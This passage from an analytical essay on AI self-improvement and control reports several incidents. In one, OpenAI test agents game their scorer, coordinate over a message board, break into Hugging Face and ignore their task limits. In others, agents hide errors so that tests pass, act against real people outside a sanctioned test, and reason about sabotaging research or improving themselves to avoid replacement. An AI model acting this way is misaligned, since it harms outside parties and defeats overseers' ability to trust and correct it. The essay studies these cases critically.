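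2. The parent studied logs of its own work on coding tasks and proposed a new feature.
3. It wrote the feature into a copy of its own code, which created a new agent.
4. The system tested the new agent on coding tasks, and added it to the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

After about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, up from 20.0%. Its new features included more precise file editing and a way to make several attempts and have a model choose among them. Stronger models have since surpassed these scores, but the experiment is still a useful example of what "rewriting itself" can mean.

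The improvement was in the scaffold. When Zhang and colleagues put a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the original scaffold, it solved 19.0% of the tasks, compared with 59.5% in the final scaffold. In a comparison where the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making further improvements.

The agents couldn't edit the weights of the underlying model, the rules for choosing parents or the benchmark, so they changed how they worked but not the standard they were judged by. Zhang and colleagues warn that the process could still amplify misalignment over successive generations if the benchmark omits a property such as safety.

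The name refers to a much older theoretical design. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after proving that

utility of rewriting now > utility of leaving the code as it is

If the program leaves its code as it is, it might still find a better rewrite later, so it doesn't accept a small improvement just because it found that one first.

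The utility function is among the axioms stored in the program, so in principle a rewrite could alter that too. But the program would first have to prove that the change was worthwhile under its present utility function. The realistic agent in the previous section had the same protection. The serious drawback is that the program must ignore every useful change that it can't prove useful. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so they used test scores instead. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem therefore doesn't apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, despite the machine's name.

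### Weights that change for one session

Chen and colleagues define test-time training as updating a model's weights during use, based on the current question or session, without a separate training phase. Suppose a user uploads the manual for an obscure programming language. The system trains briefly on the manual, changing its weights from θ to θ′, and answers the user's questions with θ′. When the session ends, it discards θ′ and returns to θ for the next user.

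A weight update that is discarded when the session ends can carry over from one task to another within that session, but it can't accumulate across sessions. For an argument about runaway improvement, it therefore belongs with in-task self-correction, even though the weights change. If the developer saves the updated weights and gives them to everyone, the update becomes lasting. It is also self-improvement if the model contributed, for example by writing the notes used for training, as in SEAL.

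Temporary weights also complicate the evidence, because fingerprints of the weights file taken before and after the session would match even though every answer in between came from different weights. Tests of the original weights θ before release also don't cover the temporary weights θ′. The method determines what acts as the judge. For example, a system that rewards agreement among the model's own answers could reward confident mistakes, though the reset would limit the damage to one session.

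### Systems that replace their own judge

Most self-improving systems keep the same evaluator throughout. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes one that improves its evaluators along with its agents. For example, an AI code reviewer scores the work of an AI programmer, and the system rewrites the code of both.

The process is divided into epochs. During each epoch, one unchanging reviewer scores all the programmers while the system develops rival reviewers. At the end, the current reviewer and its rivals judge a fixed set of cases with known answers, which Iacob and colleagues call the anchor. For code, the anchor consists of patches that have already been accepted or rejected. In the basic version, a rival replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on the anchor. When that happens, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old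 reviewer, because mixing them with new ones would combine two standards.

Sampling error could still let a worse reviewer win. If every measured score is within η (eta) of the true score on the anchor, then

true score of new reviewer ≥ true score of old reviewer − 2η

If the error is at most two points, a replacement could be up to four points worse than its predecessor. Testing every reviewer on the complete anchor would remove this error.

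On Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages, the best programmer passed 71.7% of the tasks not used in the search, compared with 69.9% when the evaluator stayed fixed. The evaluator changed, but the anchor still defined a good review. Replacing a reviewer with a better one doesn't change the objective, just as switching to a test suite that catches more bugs doesn't.

In other experiments, the standard did change. AI reviewers of scientific papers were too lenient towards AI-written papers, and a reviewer from the comparison system accepted them at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human papers. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates, but it matched the known decisions only 80%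 of the time, less often than the lenient reviewer did. Iacob and colleagues also rewarded code reviewers for rejecting previously accepted AI-written patches on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks. With GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the best programmer passed 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% when the evaluator stayed fixed.

The new rule gave a reviewer credit for rejecting any paper in the collection, even a good one. This standard differed from matching the known decisions, and it changed the reviewers' behaviour. But people wrote the rule, so the system didn't modify its own goal. It would have done so if its later behaviour had served a new standard that it had set itself, either by introducing the rule or by replacing the anchor with cases that favoured its current reviewer.

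To detect such a change, somebody has to judge the old and new evaluators from outside. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) require an independent evaluator that the improvement process can't read, train on or modify. Without one, a judge that approves its own changes could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting better. Anyone who adds tasks to the independent evaluator should either retest the earlier versions or compare all versions on tasks that haven't changed.

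In mathematics, for example, the apparent lead of the Red Queen system's best proof writer over a system designed by people depended on an AI grader that the Red Queen system had developed. With that grader and two other AI graders, the average scores were 4.33 and 4.07 out of 7. Without it, they were 4.03 and 4.08.

### From a transcript into the weights

A habit from one episode can also enter the weights if a developer trains on records of past work. Suppose the coding assistant can't find the cause of a crash, so it adds code that hides the error and returns an empty result. The test passes because it checks only that the program doesn't crash. Until a developer trains on the record, this is a bad in-task correction, and a new episode starts without it.

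The company saves the transcript along with thousands of others. A filter keeps those in which the tests passed, and a training program makes the assistant more likely to produce work like them. The next version may hide errors on its first attempt, even though it has no access to the old transcript.

The filter can also make the habit more common. Write x for the share of attempts that hide an error, p for the share of those that pass the tests, and q for the share of other attempts that pass. Among the transcripts that the filter keeps, the share with hidden errors is

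x_next = x × p / (x × p + (1 − x) × q)

Suppose the assistant hides an error in 400 of 10,000 attempts, or 4%. If 90% of these attempts pass the filter and 45% of the others do, the filter keeps 360 transcripts with hidden errors and 4,320 without, which raises the share to 7.7%. If each new version copies the habit as often as it appears in its training data, the share rises to 14.3%, 25% and 40% over three more rounds. These numbers are invented, and real training may strengthen or weaken a habit in other ways. Neither the company nor the assistant has to intend the increase, which happens because attempts with hidden errors pass more often. A memory that stores only successful episodes can favour the same habit without any training.

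The company could check whether the habit came from the transcripts by training a second copy without those that contain hidden errors. If only the first copy hides errors more often, the transcripts are the likely cause. The assistant helped change its own weights by producing the transcripts, though the new version may be better only by the filter's standard. Whether its objective also changed depends on how far the habit extends. An assistant that hides errors only in one kind of program has probably learned a bad technique. If it also conceals failures in reports and data analysis when it knows the user wants a working result, its disposition is more likely to have changed.

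### Where the cases belong

| Case | What changes | How long it lasts | Who or what judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and skills | scaffold | until someone edits or removes the files | tests, user feedback or the agent |
| Instruction file that states the purpose | scaffold and written objective | until someone restores the file | whoever approves the edit, possibly the agent |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's code | across later versions | fixed coding benchmarks |
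| Schmidhuber's Gödel machine | any part of the program | until the next proven rewrite | a proof based on the present utility function |
| Test-time training | weights | one session, unless someone saves them | depends on the training method |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | code of agents and evaluators | evaluators serve for at least one epoch | a fixed anchor, sometimes with an added rule |
| Training on transcripts | weights, and possibly the learned disposition | all later episodes | the filter that selects transcripts |

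The three-way division still works, but it needs a separate category for lasting changes to the scaffold. These can accumulate, as weight-level improvements can, but people can often read and reverse them. The location of a change also doesn't determine how long it lasts, since a skill file may outlast several models and a weight update may be gone within an hour. Goal self-modification can accompany any change that lets a system alter its instructions, dispositions or standard of success, so knowing whether a change was made to the scaffold or the weights isn't enough to tell whether the goal changed too.

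## When an argument claims too much

An argument suffers from **inflation** when its conclusion about control is stronger than the kind of change it has evidence for would support. This often happens because a single word shifts meaning. For example, "self-improvement" may mean a corrected answer in the sentence that cites an experiment and a runaway successor two sentences later. A reader can find the shift by writing the argument out as numbered premises and replacing each "self-improvement" with a plain description of what changed.

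### One slide, step by step

In its shortest form, the argument says that a system corrects its errors, so it improves itself, so it will improve without limit, so its goals will escape us. Written out, it has four steps:

1. The system corrects errors in its work during a task (the context c changes).
2. The system helps to produce a better version of itself (the weights θ change, or a successor appears).
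3. Each round of improvement leads to another at least as large, so the gains never level off (θ keeps changing).
4. The system ends up with an objective that people didn't choose and can't correct (u changes).

Each "so" in the argument relies on unstated premises. Step 2 follows from step 1 only if someone saves the corrections and trains the model on them, and the training improves first attempts at new tasks. Otherwise, a model like Llama-3.1-8B gains 25 points during a task but starts the next task no better than before. Step 3 follows from step 2 only if the feedback g reaches about 1 and stays there.

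The inference to step 4 is the weakest. More capability doesn't entail a new objective, and Omohundro expected a capable agent to protect the goal it already has. "Escape" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the objective changes, or that the objective was wrong from the start and people lose the power to correct it as the system becomes more capable. The second claim involves no goal change and is usually easier to defend, but step 4 would need to be reworded to state it clearly.

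Numbers show what merging the steps hides. The probabilities here are invented, and step 1 is taken as certain.

| Step | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Step 2, given step 1 | 0.9 |
| Step 3, given steps 1 and 2 | 0.5 |
| Step 4, given steps 1 to 3 | 0.2 |
| All of them | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09 |

A listener who is 90% sure that "AI improves itself", and hears the later steps as the same claim in stronger words, will be 90% sure of the conclusion when they should be only 9% sure. More evidence for the early steps also barely changes the probability of the conclusion. A new demonstration might raise the probability of the first step from 0.9 to 0.99, but the probability of the conclusion would rise only from 0.09 to about 0.10. Raising the probability of the last step from 0.2 to 0.4 would double it to 0.18.

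The 9% is the probability of this one route. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of reaching step 4 if the improvement levels off or never starts. The chance that it levels off or never starts is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so this adds 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275, and the total is about 12%.

A sceptic can misuse the method too. If you split an argument into ten steps and give each 80%, you get about 11%, however good the argument is. Each step's probability has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened, and many later steps would be much more likely in a world where AI research had already compounded for years.

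### Zuckerberg's glimpses

In his July 2025 open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement slow but undeniable, and said superintelligence was now in sight.

He doesn't name the systems in the letter or explain what changed in them, how long the change lasted or who judged it an improvement. He probably didn't mean in-task self-correction, which was already well known by then. A more charitable reading is that Meta's models had started to contribute to their own training or to their successors. They might have been writing code for experiments, or scoring their own answers as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which Meta researchers had helped write the year before.

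On that reading, the remark is plausible and modest, because any g above zero would produce slow but real improvement. The sentence about superintelligence requires step 3, or some other reason to expect very large gains, which a glimpse of step 2 can't provide. Neither sentence is about the systems' objectives.

### Amodei's two concerns

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much fuller argument in September 2026. His case for slowing down, which Amodei (2026) sets out in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, can be written as six premises and a conclusion:

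1. AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer.
2. The main cause is AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.
3. This process is recursive self-improvement, and it is starting across the industry.
4. Left unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI systems.
5. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack.
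6. A more capable swarm with similar misalignment could do catastrophic damage.
7. So companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models.

Premises 1 and 2 are about successors. In its November assessment, METR found that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was the main cause. This supports a good part of both premises but doesn't match them exactly. METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, not the summer of 2026, and it studied only one company. The low end of its range for the speed-up, 1.3 times, is not drastic.

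The assessment does weaken some earlier scepticism. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who complained that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who expected AI to keep progressing but was unsure whether it would speed up. Their scepticism was a reasonable response to counts of AI-written code. It is harder to defend against benchmark scores that outsiders have examined, though the redactions leave some room for it.

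Premise 3 changes the meaning of "recursive self-improvement". Three months earlier, Anthropic had reserved the term for a system that designs its successor with full autonomy, and had denied having one. Amodei uses it for AI that speeds up its developers. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the stricter version "full recursive self-improvement". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he wrote there that models can't yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could become able to "in the near future". Premise 3 is therefore true in the looser sense, but a reader who applies Anthropic's June definition will conclude that Claude was already designing its successors alone.

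Premise 4 compares two speeds, and Amodei offers evidence mostly for one of them. The premise still holds up well, because it doesn't depend on compounding or a change of objective. Suppose a company takes three months to test a new model's behaviour properly. By the time it finishes, its unreleased models are three months ahead of the tested one. If development doubles in speed, they will be ahead by what used to be six months of progress. Unless testing speeds up too, people will understand the newest models less and less.

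The attack in premise 5 is a different sort of evidence because it shows what existing models may do. Amodei describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nothing in his account suggests that they altered their weights or designed a successor during the attack. Their behavior would be just as worrying if AI research had made no progress since.

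Premise 6 joins the two concerns. Amodei imagines a swarm with greater capabilities but "a similar level of *misalignment*", so only the capability grows. But misalignment may not stay the same, since better training could reduce it and worse training could increase it. If it does persist, the danger grows with capability. Amodei also worries that such a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, but he doesn't derive that timing.

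The conclusion also needs a reason to think that extra time would help. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Current models show plenty of it, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This part of the case does not depend on what is causing the acceleration.

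Readers therefore overstate Amodei's claim when they merge his two concerns and conclude that self-improvement made the agents attack.

Amodei's remedy fits the first concern better than the second. He proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a new frontier model to improve future models, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as a start. This slows the process by which each model helps build the next, but it doesn't change any model's goals. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the level he fears. On that assumption, the waits would total 84 days under Anthropic's policy, or 360 to 540 days under Amodei's proposal.

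Other arguments from the same evidence go further. After METR's report, thezvi wrote that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that if it came that fast, it would likely kill everyone. He lists ways this could fail to happen, including new bottlenecks, mistaken estimates and the companies deciding to stop.

The extrapolation uses evidence about pace to draw a conclusion about autonomy. METR measured how fast models improve while people direct the work, and a doubling of that speed doesn't determine when people will no longer be needed. The Indian Express quotes a remark in METR's report that is better evidence on that point: there are "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Getting from autonomy to everyone's death also requires a premise about objectives or control, which no measurement of pace can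 establish.

### Bengio's proposed ban

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has called in a post for a ban on fully autonomous self-improvement. The words "fully autonomous" matter most because they concern who directs and approves the change. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, they correspond to systems that generate, check and apply their own changes without human review.

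One can make a good case for such a ban without claiming that improvements will compound or that goals will change. If no person reviews a change, nobody is in a position to notice when the new version pursues something different from the old one. Even if such a shift in goals is unlikely, the ban would be worthwhile if the shift would be harmful and hard to reverse. Replying that current models don't change their goals therefore doesn't answer this argument.

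The scope of the proposed ban is unclear. The work that METR observed at Anthropic would fall outside it, because people still direct that work. The Darwin Gödel Machine might fall inside it, although it rewrote only its scaffold. An argument claims too much if it cites the proposal as proof that companies already do what the ban would forbid, or if it assumes that the ban would stop most of the acceleration now under way.

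### Whether reflection makes goals worse

The arguments so far concern capability, but the essay *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* is about objectives. It appears in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The essay responds to the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI, because it will understand what its makers wanted, might notice that its own goals are flawed and repair them.

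The essay's reply, which is close to Omohundro's argument, is that an AI can only judge its preferences by the preferences it has. An AI that makes bad predictions about biology experiments has a reason to fix this, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no such reason to change its goal, because wanting giant cheesecakes leads to giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants.

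Humans illustrate the same point. Evolution selected our ancestors for spreading their genes, but people who learn this don't start donating as much sperm or as many eggs as they can. They judge their values by the values they already have, and prefer to love a few children.

The essay also predicts that reflection will change an AI's goals, which seems to contradict Omohundro's prediction. The two differ because the essay starts from a different sort of agent, one with conflicting impulses rather than a consistent utility function. Such an agent has to resolve those conflicts somehow, and small accidents early on could decide which preferences it keeps. The essay predicts that the agent's goals will eventually stop changing, at a point it calls reflective equilibrium. Goals could therefore drift at first and become very stable later.

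The essay's most useful example is curiosity. Suppose training gives an AI an impulse to explore, because exploring tends to yield useful information. Once the AI can calculate how much information is worth, it may delete the impulse. If it valued curiosity only as a means, it has replaced a crude method with a better one without changing its objective. But if it valued curiosity for its own sake, the same edit removes part of its objective. Either way, the edit is a loss to a developer who hoped the impulse would grow into something like human curiosity.

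The argument is convincing against the hope that an AI will share its designer's wishes once it understands them, because understanding a wish doesn't supply a reason to share it. The argument is weaker as a prediction that self-modification will make goals stranger, because it rests on analogies with people and evolution rather than experiments. It also assumes an AI that can deliberately edit its own mind. A language model with frozen weights can't do this, and would have to write the data or code that trains its successor. The prediction shouldn't be applied to a model that rewrites an essay or helps its developers write training code.

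### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

The lawyer Peter Salib starts from similar premises but reaches a reassuring conclusion in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He takes the standard case that advanced AI is dangerous to people and applies it to an AI deciding whether to build a better one. That case rests on the claims that any level of capability can go with any goal, that most goals give a system reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off, and that alignment (getting a system to pursue the intended goals) is hard. None of these claims depends on the creator being human, so an AI that builds a more capable successor runs the same risk as people do. Salib writes of AIs' fears and wants, but explains that readers can take these words as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

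He considers several ways the AI could try to pass on its goal. Suppose its training reward counts the paper clips it makes. If it gives the successor a copy of that reward, the successor is rewarded only for its own paper clips, so the two compete for metal.

The AI could instead tie both systems to one shared reward. But the reward differs from the disposition that training produces. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal, because bending metal made paper clips. The second, trained on the same reward, might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. It would make more paper clips, but the result would be a disaster by the first AI's values.

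An experiment shows how an AI's disposition can differ from what it was rewarded for. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where each chest took one key to open and keys were scarce. They then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

An AI that recognises this danger should wait until it can align its successor. Salib expects the relevant abilities to arrive in order of difficulty. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. So an AI is likely to see the risk before it can improve itself, and to be able to improve itself before it can do so safely. He predicts that progress would level off at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". On a Lawfare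 podcast he made a weaker claim, that the danger from recursive self-improvement would then be "somewhat lower" than in the standard story.

Salib also thinks that AIs could cooperate to avoid an arms race, for example by showing one another their code. They might even delay human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. That possibility is not reassuring, because people would already have lost control of a system that secretly sabotaged its developers' work.

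Salib and the book's supplement disagree less about an AI's goals than about how it would improve itself. Both predict that an AI would judge changes by its present preferences and that training will produce goals nobody intended. Salib describes an AI whose main way to improve itself is training, which could affect its goals in ways it can't foresee. The supplement describes one that edits itself deliberately and approves of each edit. An AI could refuse the first kind of change and accept the second without being inconsistent.

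### Replies to Salib

Many improvements don't change a system's objective. When Salib posted a shorter version of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, readers suggested faster processors, better models of the world, and narrow AI tools that work under the original system's direction. A system could also run many copies of itself and delete each one after a single task, so the copies would have little time to become rivals.

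The paper addresses some of this. It says better hardware would be a fairly safe form of self-improvement, but that an AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would notice, and that a mind running much faster might develop different priorities. Replying on the forum as petersalib, Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but thought it hard to be certain which and expected them to bring smaller gains.

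Later experiments weaken this defence, since the Darwin Gödel Machine made large gains without changing its model's weights. An AI can also read a change to its scaffold before accepting it, which it can't do with a change to billions of weights. We don't know whether scaffold changes could take a system far beyond human ability.

In the same discussion, Salib suggested that "self-improvement" should mean changes that could plausibly alter a model's goals in unplanned ways. That definition makes his thesis easier to defend but reduces it to the much narrower claim that an AI will avoid improvements that endanger its goals. The thesis then no longer implies a plateau, because the AI can still pursue every other improvement.

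A second reply is that an AI might solve alignment for itself. Salib accepts that it would then improve itself without hesitation. But it would align its successor with its own goals, not ours, so people would gain only a delay. That delay might be shortest for AIs with the simplest goals, if simple goals are easier to check in a successor.

Salib answers that the problem is about equally hard for AIs and for people. If AIs could solve it easily, people probably could too, and if it is hard, people get time to solve it first. This reasoning depends heavily on the difficulty being equal. An AI that could run thousands of test copies might have an advantage over human researchers, while one that couldn't interpret its own weights would share their main difficulty. Salib's argument includes no measurement that would settle which matters more.

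Some readers proposed that an AI could modify itself in small steps, test each result and return to a backup if its values had changed. Salib replied that the modified AI wouldn't want to go back. This is right if the modified version makes the decision. If the original stays in charge and tests the new version in isolation, his reply mostly doesn't apply, and the remaining problem is whether the test would detect a small change in values.

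An AI might also risk improving itself because waiting is worse. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to a future in which it stays as it is, 2 to one with a better successor that shares its goals, and 0 to one with a successor that doesn't. If it thinks a successor has a 30% chance of sharing its goals, improving is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so it prefers to stay as it is. Now suppose that if it doesn't improve, there is a 90% chance that its developer will replace it with a model that has other goals. Not improving is then worth only 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so it prefers to improve. Salib points out that developers tend to stop running obsolete models. He treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it is equally a reason for them to improve themselves quickly.

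The most practical limit on Salib's argument is that AIs may not be the ones who decide whether to build better AI. Salib doesn't count it as self-improvement when people improve AI using systems that have no awareness of their own goals, though he calls this a serious danger. He also warns that people could push AI past human ability themselves. In 2026, people at the AI companies chose to train new models and used existing ones to help. This work didn't require any model to want a successor, and at Anthropic it sped up. The predicted plateau assumed that AIs would make the decision, so these events don't refute it, but they make it a poor guide to what companies will do next.

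### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Separating the kinds of change resolves some of these disagreements. Anthropic's "We are not there yet" and Amodei's "starting to happen" describe the same situation using different definitions. Salib's claim about a reluctant AI is compatible with METR's evidence of faster progress, because he considers what an AI would choose, while METR measured what people achieved with AI's help. A system's goals can shift, as the supplement describes, until it has settled its inner conflicts, and then remain stable, as Omohundro describes.

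Other disagreements are about facts, and better definitions won't settle them. Amodei, thezvi and their critics disagree about how soon AI could build its successors without people, and how much each gain would contribute to the next. Amodei thinks companies can build AI safely if they slow down, while Häggström thinks slowing down isn't enough and they have to stop.

Salib's paper and the supplement raise the harder question of whether a successor keeps the disposition of the system that helped to train it. If it usually does, an AI has less reason to avoid improving itself, and a developer who gets one generation right has a good chance with the next. If it usually doesn't, Salib's AI has reason to hesitate, but people who train successors anyway can't rely on tests of the earlier model. Researchers could study this on a small scale now by having one model produce the training data for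 the next over several generations and testing whether each keeps the original disposition.

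## When an argument claims too little

The opposite mistake is **deflation**, in which the conclusion about control is weaker than the evidence supports. It is easy to make because it often starts from a true premise:

1. No system rewrites itself, so there is no new control problem.
2. The system only corrects itself within a task, so any danger ends with the task.
3. Its goals haven't changed, so it is safe.

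A system that never changes can already be able and disposed to do serious harm, yet all three inferences treat the absence of a change as evidence of control. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, and the published accounts are detailed enough to check each inference against them.

### What Bentley and Salvaggio deny

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, stated the first premise in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* in October 2026. He called it "nonsense" to think that an AI will "magically" start generating better and better AIs by itself. He argued that such a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. He added that programs that refine their performance through feedback have existed for decades. The article had just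 described A-Evolve-Training, an experiment that supports his doubt because the model it produced never trained a successor.

Bentley denies that AI will produce a line of better successors without help. His published remarks don't address whether people can control the systems they already have, so anyone who cites him on control is drawing their own inference.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues more narrowly that progress on tasks a program can check, such as coding, doesn't show progress in the other abilities that exponential self-improvement would need. He accepts that models have improved at checkable tasks and credits a training method that rewards verifiably correct answers. He also asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to, and compares a closed improvement loop to a microphone picking up its own speaker, which recalls the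 collapse of models trained on their own majority answers.

His best evidence is an experiment in which models worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, an AI conference. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The models managed the engineering but didn't make good use of feedback or change course when an approach had clearly failed.

This is a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion is close. But it doesn't reassure us about control, because an agent that can't tell when to give up may keep trying long after a person would have stopped. Salib doubts that AI would even want to improve itself, but still warns that it could hack, deceive people and control weapons without any self-improvement.

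### What the agents did in July

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only that flaw and stated that any other approach would fail. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without general internet access, but left off many of the safeguards it uses in its public products.

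The two main accounts of what followed are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Many of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI counted 198 of 898 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed came from this group. Some of the stuck agents found they could leave messages for others through a shared service. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They took control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents later gained administrator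 access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI reported no effect on customer data.

Judging by their written reasoning, the agents had a narrow motive. They could already produce the right flags by cheating, but they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a scorer would also check how they got the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. An AI classifier sorted 100 agents that joined at the busiest time by their main motive, which was interest in the scorer for about 60 and interest in solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators had little time to check this sorting, and OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions in its own account.

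OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, unlike the one the agents thought they might face. They could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks without the attack.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One went ahead anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that considered alerting a person and found only three to six, none of which alerted anyone.

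### Whether anything changed

These were evaluation runs, which don't update weights, and no agent designed a successor. The first premise was therefore true throughout, yet people still lost control of the agents for days.

Earlier changes to the weights may have contributed. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed for hidden files and evaluation code during a training run that fed into the main model behind the attack, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. This is the route from transcript to weights described earlier. OpenAI's training process made the update before July.

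The second premise turned out to be false, even with the weights fixed. The agents' messages outlasted the runs in which they were written. One agent that had concluded its task was impossible gave its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. The message board worked as a shared memory that nobody at OpenAI had built. A few days earlier, OpenAI had accidentally erased a previous board and its notes while repairing the service. The agents still had the disposition to seek out other agents, and they were communicating again within a day of the new runs starting.

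Even if the agents had kept nothing they learned after each run ended, they would still have intruded on Hugging Face's servers. Fortune (2026) described the AI as "just completing a task" in a heading for its account of the attack, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may well be right, but a system can do a great deal of harm while completing a task. The agents' reasoning, published four weeks later, also shows that many of them recognised they were going beyond their assigned task.

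Whether the objective changed depends on what "objective" means. The written instructions and the dispositions stored in the weights stayed the same, but what some agents worked towards changed. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes, and describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access and information for the group. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't authorise it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on.

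This resembles the inherited goal drift that Menon and colleagues measured, since the new goal came from text that other agents had written. It's harder to say whether it was goal self-modification, because that depends on whether the system is a single agent, which got its new goal from outside, or the whole group, which wrote the messages that redirected its members.

The third inference fails even for agents that never drifted, because an unchanged goal is reassuring only if it was safe to begin with. An agent whose only goal was still to pass its task had a reason to attack the scorer, and so to attack Hugging Face. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the case a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing task success in ways its makers didn't intend.

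Showing a failure of control does not require showing malice. Townhall's opinion piece *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) misses this when it argues that the problem was human judgement, "not artificial intelligence spontaneously developing malicious intent". People did make serious mistakes in July, but an ordinary program in the same badly isolated test would not have broken into another company.

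### The UK institute's 122 runs

A second case came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before and after release. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs in which agents from seven models attacked simulated computer networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

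Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These rates don't carry over to ordinary use. The numbers are small, and many of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. The runs also weren't fully independent, because agents in some of them picked up material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI also couldn't tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

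AISI's account involves no new weights and no new goal. In AISI's view, the agent took these actions to complete its assigned task, and deception emerged without anyone asking for it. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", a good name for completing a task by means that nobody wanted.

### How long the messages take to read

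Oversight of a fixed system can still fail if the system produces more than people can check. Suppose a person needs one minute for each of the 70,000 messages and files:

70,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,167 hours

That is about 29 weeks of full-time work for one reader. The three investigators had six days. At eight hours a day they had 144 hours between them, enough for about 8,600 items, or 12% of the total.

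One minute is only a convenient guess. Many messages were a line of abbreviations, while some of the roughly 6,000 files would take far longer. Still, the total reading time is less alarming than it looks, because the agents produced the material over about five days. A large company could have kept up by assigning some 30 people to read full-time.

They wouldn't have had to read everything either. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the items on the board concerned the attack, so the chance that five items picked at random would all be about something else was roughly 1% (0.4⁵). Anyone who knew about the board and could follow the abbreviations would very probably have noticed.

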